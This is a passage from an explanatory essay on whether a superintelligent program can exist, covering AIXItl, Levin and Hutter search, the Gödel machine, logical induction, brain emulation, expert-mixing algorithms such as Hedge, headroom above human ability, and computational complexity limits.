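If l is 100 bits, enough for only about a dozen characters of text, and t is a million operations, each action takes about 10³⁶ operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action, about three times the age of the universe.

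The set-up takes far more computation, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. If the proofs can have up to 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ operations. Hutter calls the factor of 2ˡ unreasonably large and expects it to be very difficult to remove without losing generality.

AIXItl is short. Its length grows only with the logarithms of its limits, so doubling l adds about one bit. This is consistent with Legg's finding that powerful predictors must be complex. Legg's complex predictor needs information about which programs will run forever, but AIXItl doesn't, because it cuts every program off after a fixed time.

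Hutter infers that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, in the same time up to a very large constant factor. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because it only compares AIXItl with programs that can justify their choices. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 but can only prove that it will earn at least 0.2, while another would earn 0.6 and can prove at least 0.5. AIXItl follows the second program and gives up a third of the available reward.

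This gap is serious because neither people nor today's most capable AI systems, which are large neural networks, have a proven lower bound on their expected reward in all computable environments. Hutter acknowledges that a program might produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that finding a good action can be completely separate from justifying it above a certain level of complexity, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a numerical bound. Some programs that never overestimate their expected reward may also have no proof of this, or only a very long one.

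AIXItl can also change programs at every step, so each program has to be able to continue what another one started. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually harder than replacing a player between games.

Hutter sees a resemblance between AIXItl and human deliberation, in which a person considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences and picks the best. AIXItl differs in that it requires rigorous proofs and finds them by blind search. Hutter considers this slower than human thinking, but no worse in the quality of its results.

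### Levin search and Hutter's search

We have to set AIXItl's limits in advance. Levin search, which Levin had already found in 1973, works without such limits on problems where we can check a proposed solution, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each one a share of the time that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. It stops as soon as any program produces a solution that passes the check.

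If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin search takes roughly 2^ℓ · t steps. For a 30-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10¹² steps, or about 20 minutes on a laptop. For a 100-bit program that is just as fast, the supercomputer in the previous example would need 40 million years.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. In this sense, Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber reports that a system that extended Levin search by reusing earlier solutions learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

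Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His method starts from a precise specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It divides its time between searching for proofs that other programs give the same answers within certain time limits, calculating those limits for the case at hand, and running whichever program currently has the shortest limit. Apart from some smaller terms, it takes at most five times as long as any program with such a proof, plus a constant.

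The constant accounts for almost all of the computation. It grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits it is more than 10³⁰¹ steps. Hutter's search therefore becomes competitive only on problems so large that 10³⁰¹ steps are a small part of the total. Hutter mentions it as an elegant theoretical answer to AIXItl's factor of 2ˡ, and as theory it is, but it replaces that huge multiplier with a huge number of initial steps.

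Encryption shows how misleading it can be to ignore computing time. To read a message encrypted with the common RSA system, an outsider has to find the two prime factors of a public number. AIXI can do this easily, because a very short program describes the solution and AIXI has unlimited computing time. AIXItl could also find the factors during its set-up and then decrypt messages quickly, but Hutter notes that no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

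### The Gödel machine

Levin search and Hutter's search never change their own instructions. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in its environment and spends part of its time searching for proofs about its own code. The proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment.

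The machine changes its code only after proving that this will lead to more expected reward than keeping the current code. If it kept the current code, it would continue searching for a better change, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore can't get stuck with a change that looks good at first but blocks a better one it could have proved useful.

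A Gödel machine can also rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs. It might start with blind search and replace it with something much faster, which AIXItl can't do. But it must first use its existing search method to find a proof that the replacement is worthwhile, and such a proof may be long or may not exist. The machine is named after the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved that every consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. If a useful change has no proof in the machine's system, the machine will never make it.

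The Gödel machine's guarantee is weaker than AIXItl's in one respect. Hutter can specify in advance which programs AIXItl will match, whereas a Gödel machine may never improve on the method it started with.

### Logical induction

All these methods except Levin search depend on formal proofs, and a proof is useless until it is complete. People often form sensible opinions about mathematical questions long before anyone settles them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable procedure that does something similar by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them daily.

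"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents. Traders buy and sell shares according to fixed strategies, each of which must run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient program. The prices are good enough if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

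To achieve this, the procedure simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. If the prices had a flaw that an efficient trader could exploit forever, that trader would gain money and push the prices towards better values.

A diagonal argument also applies to this procedure. Consider the statement "the market price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share in it is worth a dollar. Otherwise the share is worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach 50 cents over time. A trader could profit by buying just below 50 cents and selling at 50, but each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change, so no trader can react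 to an arbitrarily small difference.

Putnam's argument still applies, because a program can run the market and compute a sequence that defeats it, but that program would take longer than any trader is allowed to. Legg's almost universal predictor avoids its diagonal sequence in the same way. A computable procedure can do well against all rivals of a certain speed if it is much slower than they are.

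Logical induction has two drawbacks as a model of superintelligence. It forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. Its guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a trader may make a lot of money before the prices improve.

### The cost of exhaustive search

AIXItl, Levin search and Hutter's search all go through programs or proofs in a fixed order, without using what they learn from one candidate to choose the next. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Suppose it had spent every one of them on testing programs, at one operation per program. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, and

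$$2^{400}\approx 2.6\times 10^{120}$$

so the search would have run out just before completing the programs of 400 bits. That is 50 characters of text, about one line of code.

The assumptions make little difference to the limit. If each test takes a trillion operations, the limit falls by 40 bits, to about 360. At one operation per test, a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second could test all programs of up to about 85 bits in a year, and a second year would add one bit.

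A programming language with suitable built-in functions could bring a particular program within reach, but somebody would have to write those functions first.

The limit doesn't rule out powerful programs of 400 bits or fewer. AIXItl and Legg's almost universal predictor are both fairly short, but far too slow to use. A program that is both powerful and fast probably needs to contain a lot of knowledge, which makes it too long for blind search to find. The 400-bit limit doesn't apply to searches that use structure, such as neural network training, which routinely produces programs of many billions of bits.

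## Does some program outperform a human being?

Hutter's inference about AIXItl starts with a condition: if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too. None of the results so far show that any machine meets this condition on the tasks people care about. No program can strictly dominate a human over all computable environments, so an argument for a superior program has to rely on another sense of "better". There are four main candidates:

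- Emulation: a program that behaves like a person could run faster than a brain, in many copies and with more memory. This would give superiority on human tasks.
- Patching: a program could act as a person does, but call a specialised program wherever one is available. This would give average superiority.
- Mixing: a program could follow both a person and a rival, and shift towards whichever does better. This would give low regret.
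- Headroom: evolution had little reason to bring human brains close to the best possible performance. If they are far from it, some program is superior on human tasks.

### Emulating a person

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) bases the emulation argument on three premises. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. The second is that people will be able to emulate this machine, that is, to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The third is that such an emulation would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level.

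The second premise is a prediction about technology, and the existence claim doesn't need it. That claim requires only that some program would produce the behaviour, whether or not anybody ever writes it. An essay on the Oxford Martin School's website derives this from the universality of computation, which it describes as a deep property of the laws of physics. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like.

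If the emulation makes each choice with about the same probability as the person would, its expected reward is about the same as the person's in every environment. It doesn't have to predict what the person will do next. Tiny disturbances can change a person's choices, much as they change the weather, so the original and the emulation would soon make different choices.

John Searle and Ned Block have objected that an emulation might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, and a policy is likewise defined only by behaviour.

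### Could human thought be uncomputable?

If some human thinking is uncomputable, a simulation of the brain might leave out something important. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows some human thinking is uncomputable. If a machine proves mathematical statements by fixed, consistent rules, there is some true statement it can't prove. Lucas held that a person can see that this statement is true, so the person isn't that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to every other machine. Roger Penrose later defended a similar conclusion and looked for the uncomputable process in quantum physics.

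The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the statement is true. Gödel's theorem guarantees its truth only if the machine's rules are consistent. People may be able to confirm consistency for a simple set of rules, but the rules that reproduce a mathematician's reasoning would be enormously complicated, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. Someone who can't tell whether the rules are consistent can't use Gödel's theorem to show that the statement is true.

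Chalmers also replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanical system, and engineers could build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. Artificial superintelligence could then still be possible, but this doesn't show that a superintelligent algorithm is, because these systems would be doing something that no program can do.

Only a function with infinitely many possible inputs can be uncomputable. Suppose a person lives for 80 years, and in each second can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs and make finitely many distinguishable movements. A table of the probabilities of that person's responses in every possible life, rounded to 20 decimal places, is then finite. Some program contains this table and so matches the person, just as some program contains the table that matches AIXI over a fixed lifetime. That program would exist even if Penrose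 is right, but there might then be no shorter way to reproduce the person, which would make emulation hopeless in practice.

There is also an argument that computability theory rules out superintelligence itself. On this view, minds are systems that keep changing through unpredictable contact with their surroundings, which may supply information that no program could compute. Such minds can in theory do more than any fixed Turing machine, but human and artificial minds face the same limits, and faster computers don't remove them. For example, we can't settle whether Turing machines ever stop just by running them. At least one machine with only six states runs for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps before stopping.

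The conclusion depends on a very demanding definition, under which a superintelligence must solve problems that people couldn't solve even in principle. Under this argument, future machines may still solve the problems people can solve much faster and more reliably, which is enough to outperform people at those tasks. If useful information comes from the surroundings, a program with a camera or an internet connection can receive it too.

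### What an emulation gains from better hardware

A program that only matches a person is not superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. An emulated brain would get some of them immediately, while others would require changes to its design.

| Advantage | What it allows | Would an emulated person have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Yes |
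| Lossless replication | Copying a system together with everything it has learned | Yes |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Yes |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Only as far as the whole emulation runs faster |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more information in mind | Partly, through fast access to stored notes |
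| Sharing of experience | Passing on what one copy has learned to all the others | Probably not without knowing how brains store memories |

Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. He says emulation is not obviously an extendible method, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. He compares it to reproduction, since having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. He thinks we would have to modify emulations, or use them to help find another method, to create anything more intelligent than people.

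But speed does affect what an agent can achieve in a limited time. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes less than nine hours. Suppose a person has three minutes for each chess move. Within those three minutes, a fast enough program could emulate that person for a simulated week, with a simulated board and notebook, and then play the move the emulation chose. The program's policy would differ from the person's and would probably be better.

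A single program could also emulate, all at once, the tens of thousands of experts whom Genewein and colleagues use as their standard for superintelligence. Running at ten times human speed, it would do the group's ten years of thinking in one year. So if the emulation premise is true, a program exists that meets a very high standard of superintelligence, at least for problems that thinking can solve.

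Many problems also require waiting. Genewein and colleagues point out that building things takes time, and so do experiments that a computer can't simulate precisely enough. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. Even at 1,000 times human speed, the emulated group would need just over five years. It could finish in about a year only if the original project included no more than about one year of waiting.

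Copies of the same person share that person's blind spots. A thousand copies of a weak chess player can examine a thousand lines of play, but if none of them understands a position, a vote among them won't help much. Emulating many different experts reduces this problem, but with emulation alone, every copy still thinks in a human way.

### Adding specialised programs

Patching gets around the limits of human thinking by using programs that work differently. Suppose a program acts as a particular person would, and we add an instruction to play the move a strong chess engine recommends in any chess position. The patched program plays chess better than the person and does everything else just as well.

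A reader commenting on *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), a blog post by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, made a more ambitious claim. The commenter thinks there exists, in the mathematical sense, a collection of algorithms that someone could patch together to recognise patterns far better than humans in every context where humans recognise patterns. Grace replied that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but doubted that the argument the commenter had in mind established it.

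Programs have outperformed humans at some tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* mentions the chess computer Deep Blue; IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011; and a program written in 1956 that found a more elegant proof of a theorem than the one in a famous logic textbook.

Patching fails where the environment rewards a blunder. A parent who plays chess with a young child may want to lose, and playing the engine's moves will ruin the game. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) mentions in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that grandmasters occasionally try to win by creating an amusing arrangement of pieces. A program that always plays the engine's move would never do this.

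We can calculate when the patch is worthwhile. Suppose the person wins 10% of games against some opponent, the engine wins 90%, and there are no draws. In ordinary games a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, but in a fraction q of games it is the other way round. The patch gains 0.8 per ordinary game and loses 0.8 per reversed game, so its average gain is:

$$0.8(1-q)-0.8q=0.8(1-2q)$$

The patched program is better on average whenever fewer than half the games reward losing. If one game in 100 does, the gain is 0.784 per game.

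A more careful program could let the emulated person decide whether to consult the engine, as people decide whether to use a calculator. It would then lose to the child on purpose, but it still wouldn't strictly dominate the person, because some environment rewards the mistake the person would have made without the engine.

If chess is one of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a gain of 0.784 in chess raises the average by less than 0.001. To be superior on virtually all human tasks, the program would need a patch for nearly every one of them, plus a way to recognise which patch to use. A chess position is easy to recognise, but it can be harder to tell whether a failing business needs an accountant or a lawyer. Someone would also have to supply the superhuman skills, because patching only combines existing ones.

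### Mixing a person with a rival

Mixing doesn't require knowing in advance who is better at what. Suppose a program has to decide every day whether to forecast rain. It has two advisers, an emulated human forecaster and a rival program. Each wrong forecast counts as a loss of 1 and each correct one as a loss of 0.

An algorithm called Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced, works as follows:

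1. It gives each adviser an equal weight.
2. Each day it picks one adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows that forecast.
3. After seeing the weather, it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

For two advisers and 10,000 days, the usual choice of η is about 0.024, so each wrong forecast reduces an adviser's weight by about 2.3%. When one adviser has made 100 fewer mistakes than the other, the algorithm follows the better adviser about 91% of the time. When the difference is 200 mistakes, it does so about 99% of the time.

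The guarantee follows from the total weight of the advisers. Whenever Hedge expects a loss, its advisers are losing weight, but the total can't fall below the weight of the best adviser. With N advisers, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, this limits how far Hedge's expected loss can exceed the best adviser's:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is the cost of learning slowly, which is high when η is small. The second is the cost of overreacting to chance, which is high when η is large. As *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains, setting η to √(8 ln N / T) gives:

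$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

For two advisers and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 59. A simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a limit twice as high, about 118.

Suppose Hedge is run in one of two climates, with no information about which. In the first, the human forecaster would make 2,000 mistakes and the rival 1,500. Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most 1,559, which is at least 441 fewer than the human's. In the second, the human would make 1,000 mistakes and the rival 5,000. Hedge's expected number is then at most 1,059, which is at most 59 more than the human's.

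Increasing the number of advisers to a million raises the limit over 10,000 rounds only from 59 to 263. With the original number of advisers, the limit per round falls from 0.0059 after 10,000 rounds to 0.0006 after a million, if η is chosen to suit the number of rounds.

No algorithm can always match the best adviser. Suppose one adviser always forecasts rain, the other always forecasts dry weather, and a fair coin decides the weather. Over 10,000 rounds, any algorithm will make 5,000 mistakes on average, while the luckier adviser will make about 40 fewer. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on Hedge's worst-case rate, the square root of T ln N for T rounds and N advisers, by more than a constant factor.

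Mixing comes closer to dominance than patching does. In every problem of this kind, the mixture is at most slightly worse than the person, and it is far better than the person wherever the rival is. It can learn to follow the person in a game that rewards losing. But it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the better of the two advisers, so mixing adds nothing if the rival is no better than the person.

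### Why mixing fails when actions have lasting effects

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Most human decisions do change what happens next, and then Hedge's guarantee can be almost worthless.

Suppose a program on a foggy mountain gives equal weight to a human guide and a rival adviser. In the first round, the guide recommends turning back and the rival recommends walking on, which leads over a cliff. The program follows the rival with probability one half. If it falls, it loses 1 in every remaining round, whatever either adviser recommends. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected loss is 5,000, whereas the guide alone would have lost nothing.

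This doesn't contradict the theorem, because regret compares the advisers only on the situations that actually occurred. At the bottom of the cliff, the guide's advice is as useless as the rival's, so a program that falls has a regret of only 1, from the first step. The theorem doesn't cover what would have happened if the program had followed the guide from the start.

Actions that aren't fatal can also cause this problem. In the earlier game, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the opponent begins by cooperating and then copies the program's previous move, a human adviser who always cooperates would earn 3 per round. But defecting earns more in any given round, whatever the opponent does in that round, so Hedge gradually shifts all its weight to an adviser who always defects. It ends up earning about 1 per round, though its regret appears negligible.

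De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, note that the usual guarantee assumes a fixed sequence of states. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a better measure, policy regret. It compares the program's reward with what it would have earned by following one policy throughout, given how the environment would have reacted to that policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls policy regret the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt.

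Arora and colleagues prove that if the environment has limited memory, meaning that its reward depends on only a limited number of past actions, an algorithm can keep its average policy regret close to zero in the long run. It can follow one adviser for a block of several rounds and judge that adviser by the reward over the whole block. Against the copying opponent, it would discover that cooperation brings more reward. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if the environment's memory is unlimited. A cliff has unlimited memory, because a single step off it determines every later reward.

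One remedy is for the program to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. They study a program that can consult a mentor, and they measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This is a severe test, because a program that is 99.9% safe in each round has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 rounds.

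They find that in general a program must either consult the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if a program could learn the mentor's kind of policy in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes are impossible, it can also learn it where they are possible, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. The program mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

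A program that contains an emulated person can consult that person as a mentor at every step. It could follow the person wherever a mistake might be permanent and try the rival's advice elsewhere. That would make it safer, but it would have to recognise the dangerous situations, and it would give up any advantage over the person in them.

### How much room is there above the human level?

Patching and mixing both need something better than a person at the task. The headroom argument is meant to show that the best possible performance is well above the human level, and it does not build on a human policy.

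Part of the answer is mathematical. Suppose we list the tasks people care about, give each a weight, and limit each to a fixed number of steps, with finitely many possible actions and percepts. At least one policy then has the highest average reward, and we can write it as a finite table that a program can follow. Some program therefore does at least as well on average as any person, even if human thought is uncomputable. It does better unless a person already achieves the best possible average.

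The existence of such a table shows very little, because its answers can be right by luck. If one of the tasks is to predict next week's lottery numbers, the table will contain them. To exclude such luck, we should average over many possible versions of each task, such as every draw the lottery might produce. The table then has no advantage at lotteries, where skill doesn't help, but it keeps any advantage that comes from drawing better conclusions from the same information. We need to know how large that advantage is.

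For some tasks, the room for improvement over human performance is small or zero. AI Impacts gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number, where people already obtain most of the available value, though a machine could still do these things faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts thinks there is much more room in tasks such as winning at Go, but says it hasn't seen a careful accounting across tasks.

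The main reason to expect a lot of room above human level is that brains evolved under tight constraints. Energy was scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. The brain's components are also slow. AI Impacts cites figures from Bostrom that neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a modern processor can run at two billion cycles per second, about ten million times faster. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, gives the top speed of signals in human nerve fibres as 75 metres per second, about four million times slower than light.

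The same chapter says that the brain can't quickly perform a calculation that needs more than about 100 steps in a row. A neuron that fires 200 times per second can fire only 100 times in half a second, while a two-gigahertz processor goes through a billion cycles. The brain compensates by doing a great many things at once, which suits recognising a face better than multiplying large numbers.

These ratios compare components, not intelligence. A computer with a clock ten million times faster than a neuron doesn't think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain's tens of billions of neurons work in parallel, and simulating one of them for a moment may take many processor cycles. The figures show only that some possible components can exceed the limits of biological ones.

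Evolution also didn't select for the abilities people now value most. Deutsch argues that the human brain evolved to preserve culture by imitation and that innovation played little part, since for hundreds of thousands of years almost nothing changed within a lifetime. If that is right, there was little selection for the ability to make scientific discoveries, and it would be surprising if humans were close to the best possible scientists.

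Differences between people are weaker evidence. *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the gap between Einstein and a "village idiot" is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse, which suggests that the human range is a small part of a long scale. But Grace warns against inferring much from the similarity of human brains. In a yard full of rocket cars, some may barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. The slow cars look almost the same as the fast ones, but someone who has built a slow car from scratch isn't necessarily close to building a fast one. Likewise, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the cleverest people may just have fewer faults in the same design. We can then learn little from the variation about how hard it is to improve the design, or how far anyone could improve it.

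Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are at a limit, either because no system could be more intelligent or because no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones. He finds this implausible but doesn't rule it out. Only the first kind of limit would mean that no superintelligent program exists. In that case evolution, working with slow neurons and a restricted energy supply, would have to have reached the best performance any program could achieve. Still, the argument that there is room above human intelligence relies on judgments of plausibility, and it doesn't measure how much room there is.

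### Are people universal explainers?

Deutsch accepts that machines could think faster than people, but denies that they could think better in any deeper sense. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asks why AIs will be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch raises the worry that AIs might be to us as we are to ants, and answers that part of this difference is just hardware, which we could fix by adding more.

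Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory can greatly affect performance. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and Deutsch himself says that people couldn't solve many versions of it within the age of the universe. A thinker that produces in an afternoon what takes a research field ten years would meet the most demanding definitions of superintelligence, even if people could eventually reach the same results.

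Patel doubts that people can easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. Pencils and computers help, but information still has to pass through eyes and hands. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that only a machine with unlimited memory is truly universal, and that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. Limits on how much a person can hold in mind also limit which theories that person can grasp.

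One contributor says a kindergartner could learn to carry out every operation of formal logic by moving symbols around. The child could then calculate the answer to an advanced problem without knowing what the answer was for, or noticing if part of it was missing. Similarly, a person with enough paper could execute a superintelligent program by hand, but they might not understand its conclusions, and one decision might take longer than a lifetime.

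Deutsch's premise also supports the emulation argument. If all thinking is computation, some program thinks as a person does, and that program can run on faster hardware with more memory. Deutsch replies that people can use the same hardware. He and those who expect superintelligence therefore disagree largely about whether to compare the program with people as they are now or with people who have upgraded themselves.

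### People with tools

Comparing a program with an isolated person would be unfair to the person, because scientists work with instruments, libraries, colleagues and computers. But if people may use any tool, including the program itself, they can copy its answers, and the program can then outperform them only by being faster.

The comparison therefore needs a fixed baseline. Chalmers sets it at current human standards and counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial systems. Genewein and colleagues prefer a large group of experts with the technology of 2010. They also consider a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. A chess engine passes this test at chess if no human adviser can improve its moves. They don't adopt this test, partly because people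 might use AI to amplify their own abilities for a long time, which would set the bar very high.

The baseline matters most for patching. The patched program beats a person at chess if the person has no chess engine, but its only advantage over a person with the same engine is speed. Mixing has the same weakness, since a person could also listen to the rival and record its successes. Either method can give a program a technical advantage over a person, but the advantage is large only if the borrowed skills are far above the human level and cover most of what people do.

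Emulated experts would have a large margin even over a group with good tools, because thousands of them could use the same tools and have ten or a thousand times as long to think. This assumes that a program can simulate a brain. If the only program that reproduced a person were a giant lookup table, it would contain no thinking to speed up. The headroom argument doesn't need this assumption, and it allows for designs much better than a fast human. It makes a large margin likely, but we would need actual programs to find out how much of the headroom is achievable.

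## Could such a program be run at a feasible cost, and could it be found?

A lookup table that plays every game perfectly exists in algorithm space, but nobody could store it. Computer scientists have raised two objections to the idea of a usable superintelligent program. One is that important problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence helps very little. The other is that useless programs outnumber the superintelligent one so heavily that no search will find it.

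### Problems that grow too hard

Suppose a van must visit 20 addresses and return to its depot, and the driver wants to know whether any route is at most 100 kilometres long. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A computer that checks a billion orders per second would need 77 years to check them all, and adding a 21st address would raise this to about 1,600 years. A faster method from the 1960s takes roughly n²2ⁿ steps for n addresses. At a billion steps per second, it would handle 20 addresses in under a second, but 60 would still take more than 100,000 years.

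Checking a proposed route is easy, because the driver only has to add up the distances. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. It belongs to the class P if a program can find the answer in polynomial time. The van's problem, a version of the travelling salesman problem, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean no such method exists, but the question was still open in late November 2026.

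These statements concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some maps, but one might still succeed on every map a delivery company will ever use.

### The argument for a ceiling

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the argument for a ceiling on AI in order to criticise it. According to this argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, from planning to proving theorems, are NP-complete or harder. Any agent can solve only small instances of such tasks, so the best possible agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and its rewards and long-term effects are only slightly greater. Simple arithmetic seems to support this. If a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

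The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of minds. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that the AI could easily do better by copying itself. Steeply rising difficulty also doesn't imply a fixed limit, because the AI can use more computers.

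In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) claims more formally that there are no "extendible methods" of building AI unless P = NP. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers had argued that AI built by such a method would go far beyond human level.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that McDermott's formal definition is too strict. It requires each improved program to solve every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, in polynomial time, whereas Chalmers's argument only requires programs that improve until they vastly outperform people. McDermott accepted this reply, but it doesn't address his other objection, that Chalmers hadn't shown any existing method to be extendible enough.

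### Outperforming people without perfect solutions

In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly restrict brains as well as machines. To outperform us, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones we evolved.

Programs also don't need to solve the worst cases. They have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, although a method that takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n points could not finish in any realistic time. Planning programs often translate a task into yes-or-no variables and conditions, then look for values that satisfy all the conditions. One such program solved a satellite planning task with about 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Trying every combination of values would have meant checking about 2^20,000,000 cases.

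Approximate solutions are often almost as useful as exact ones. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour.

Approximation doesn't always help. If every condition contains three different variables, any one of which can satisfy it, random values satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8 on every list, even when some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. So even a superintelligent program, if it runs in polynomial time, may do little better than random guessing on the hardest lists.

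A superintelligent program may be able to avoid such problems, though. Gwern mentions warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't need to recognise their surroundings. Intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages by stealing keys and tampering with computers during delivery, without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

A small advantage can also grow into a large one. A chess player who scores 94% against an opponent in single games will win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% raises its profit substantially if its profit margin is only a few per cent.

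Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. But they also identify particular tasks, such as breaking well-designed encryption directly, on which more intelligence may help very little. The limit on performance would be just above the human level only if most of the tasks people care about were like this and people were already near the limit. The travelling salesman records are evidence against both conditions, since nobody could plan a tour of 85,900 points by hand.

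### The hypotheses that fell in 2026

Much of the theory of hard problems depends on unproved hypotheses. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, better methods may reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but that fraction can't fall below some fixed limit greater than zero.

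OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that do get below every such fraction. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the number of steps is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, it is still 66% of n for 2^100 variables, and 13% for 2^10,000.

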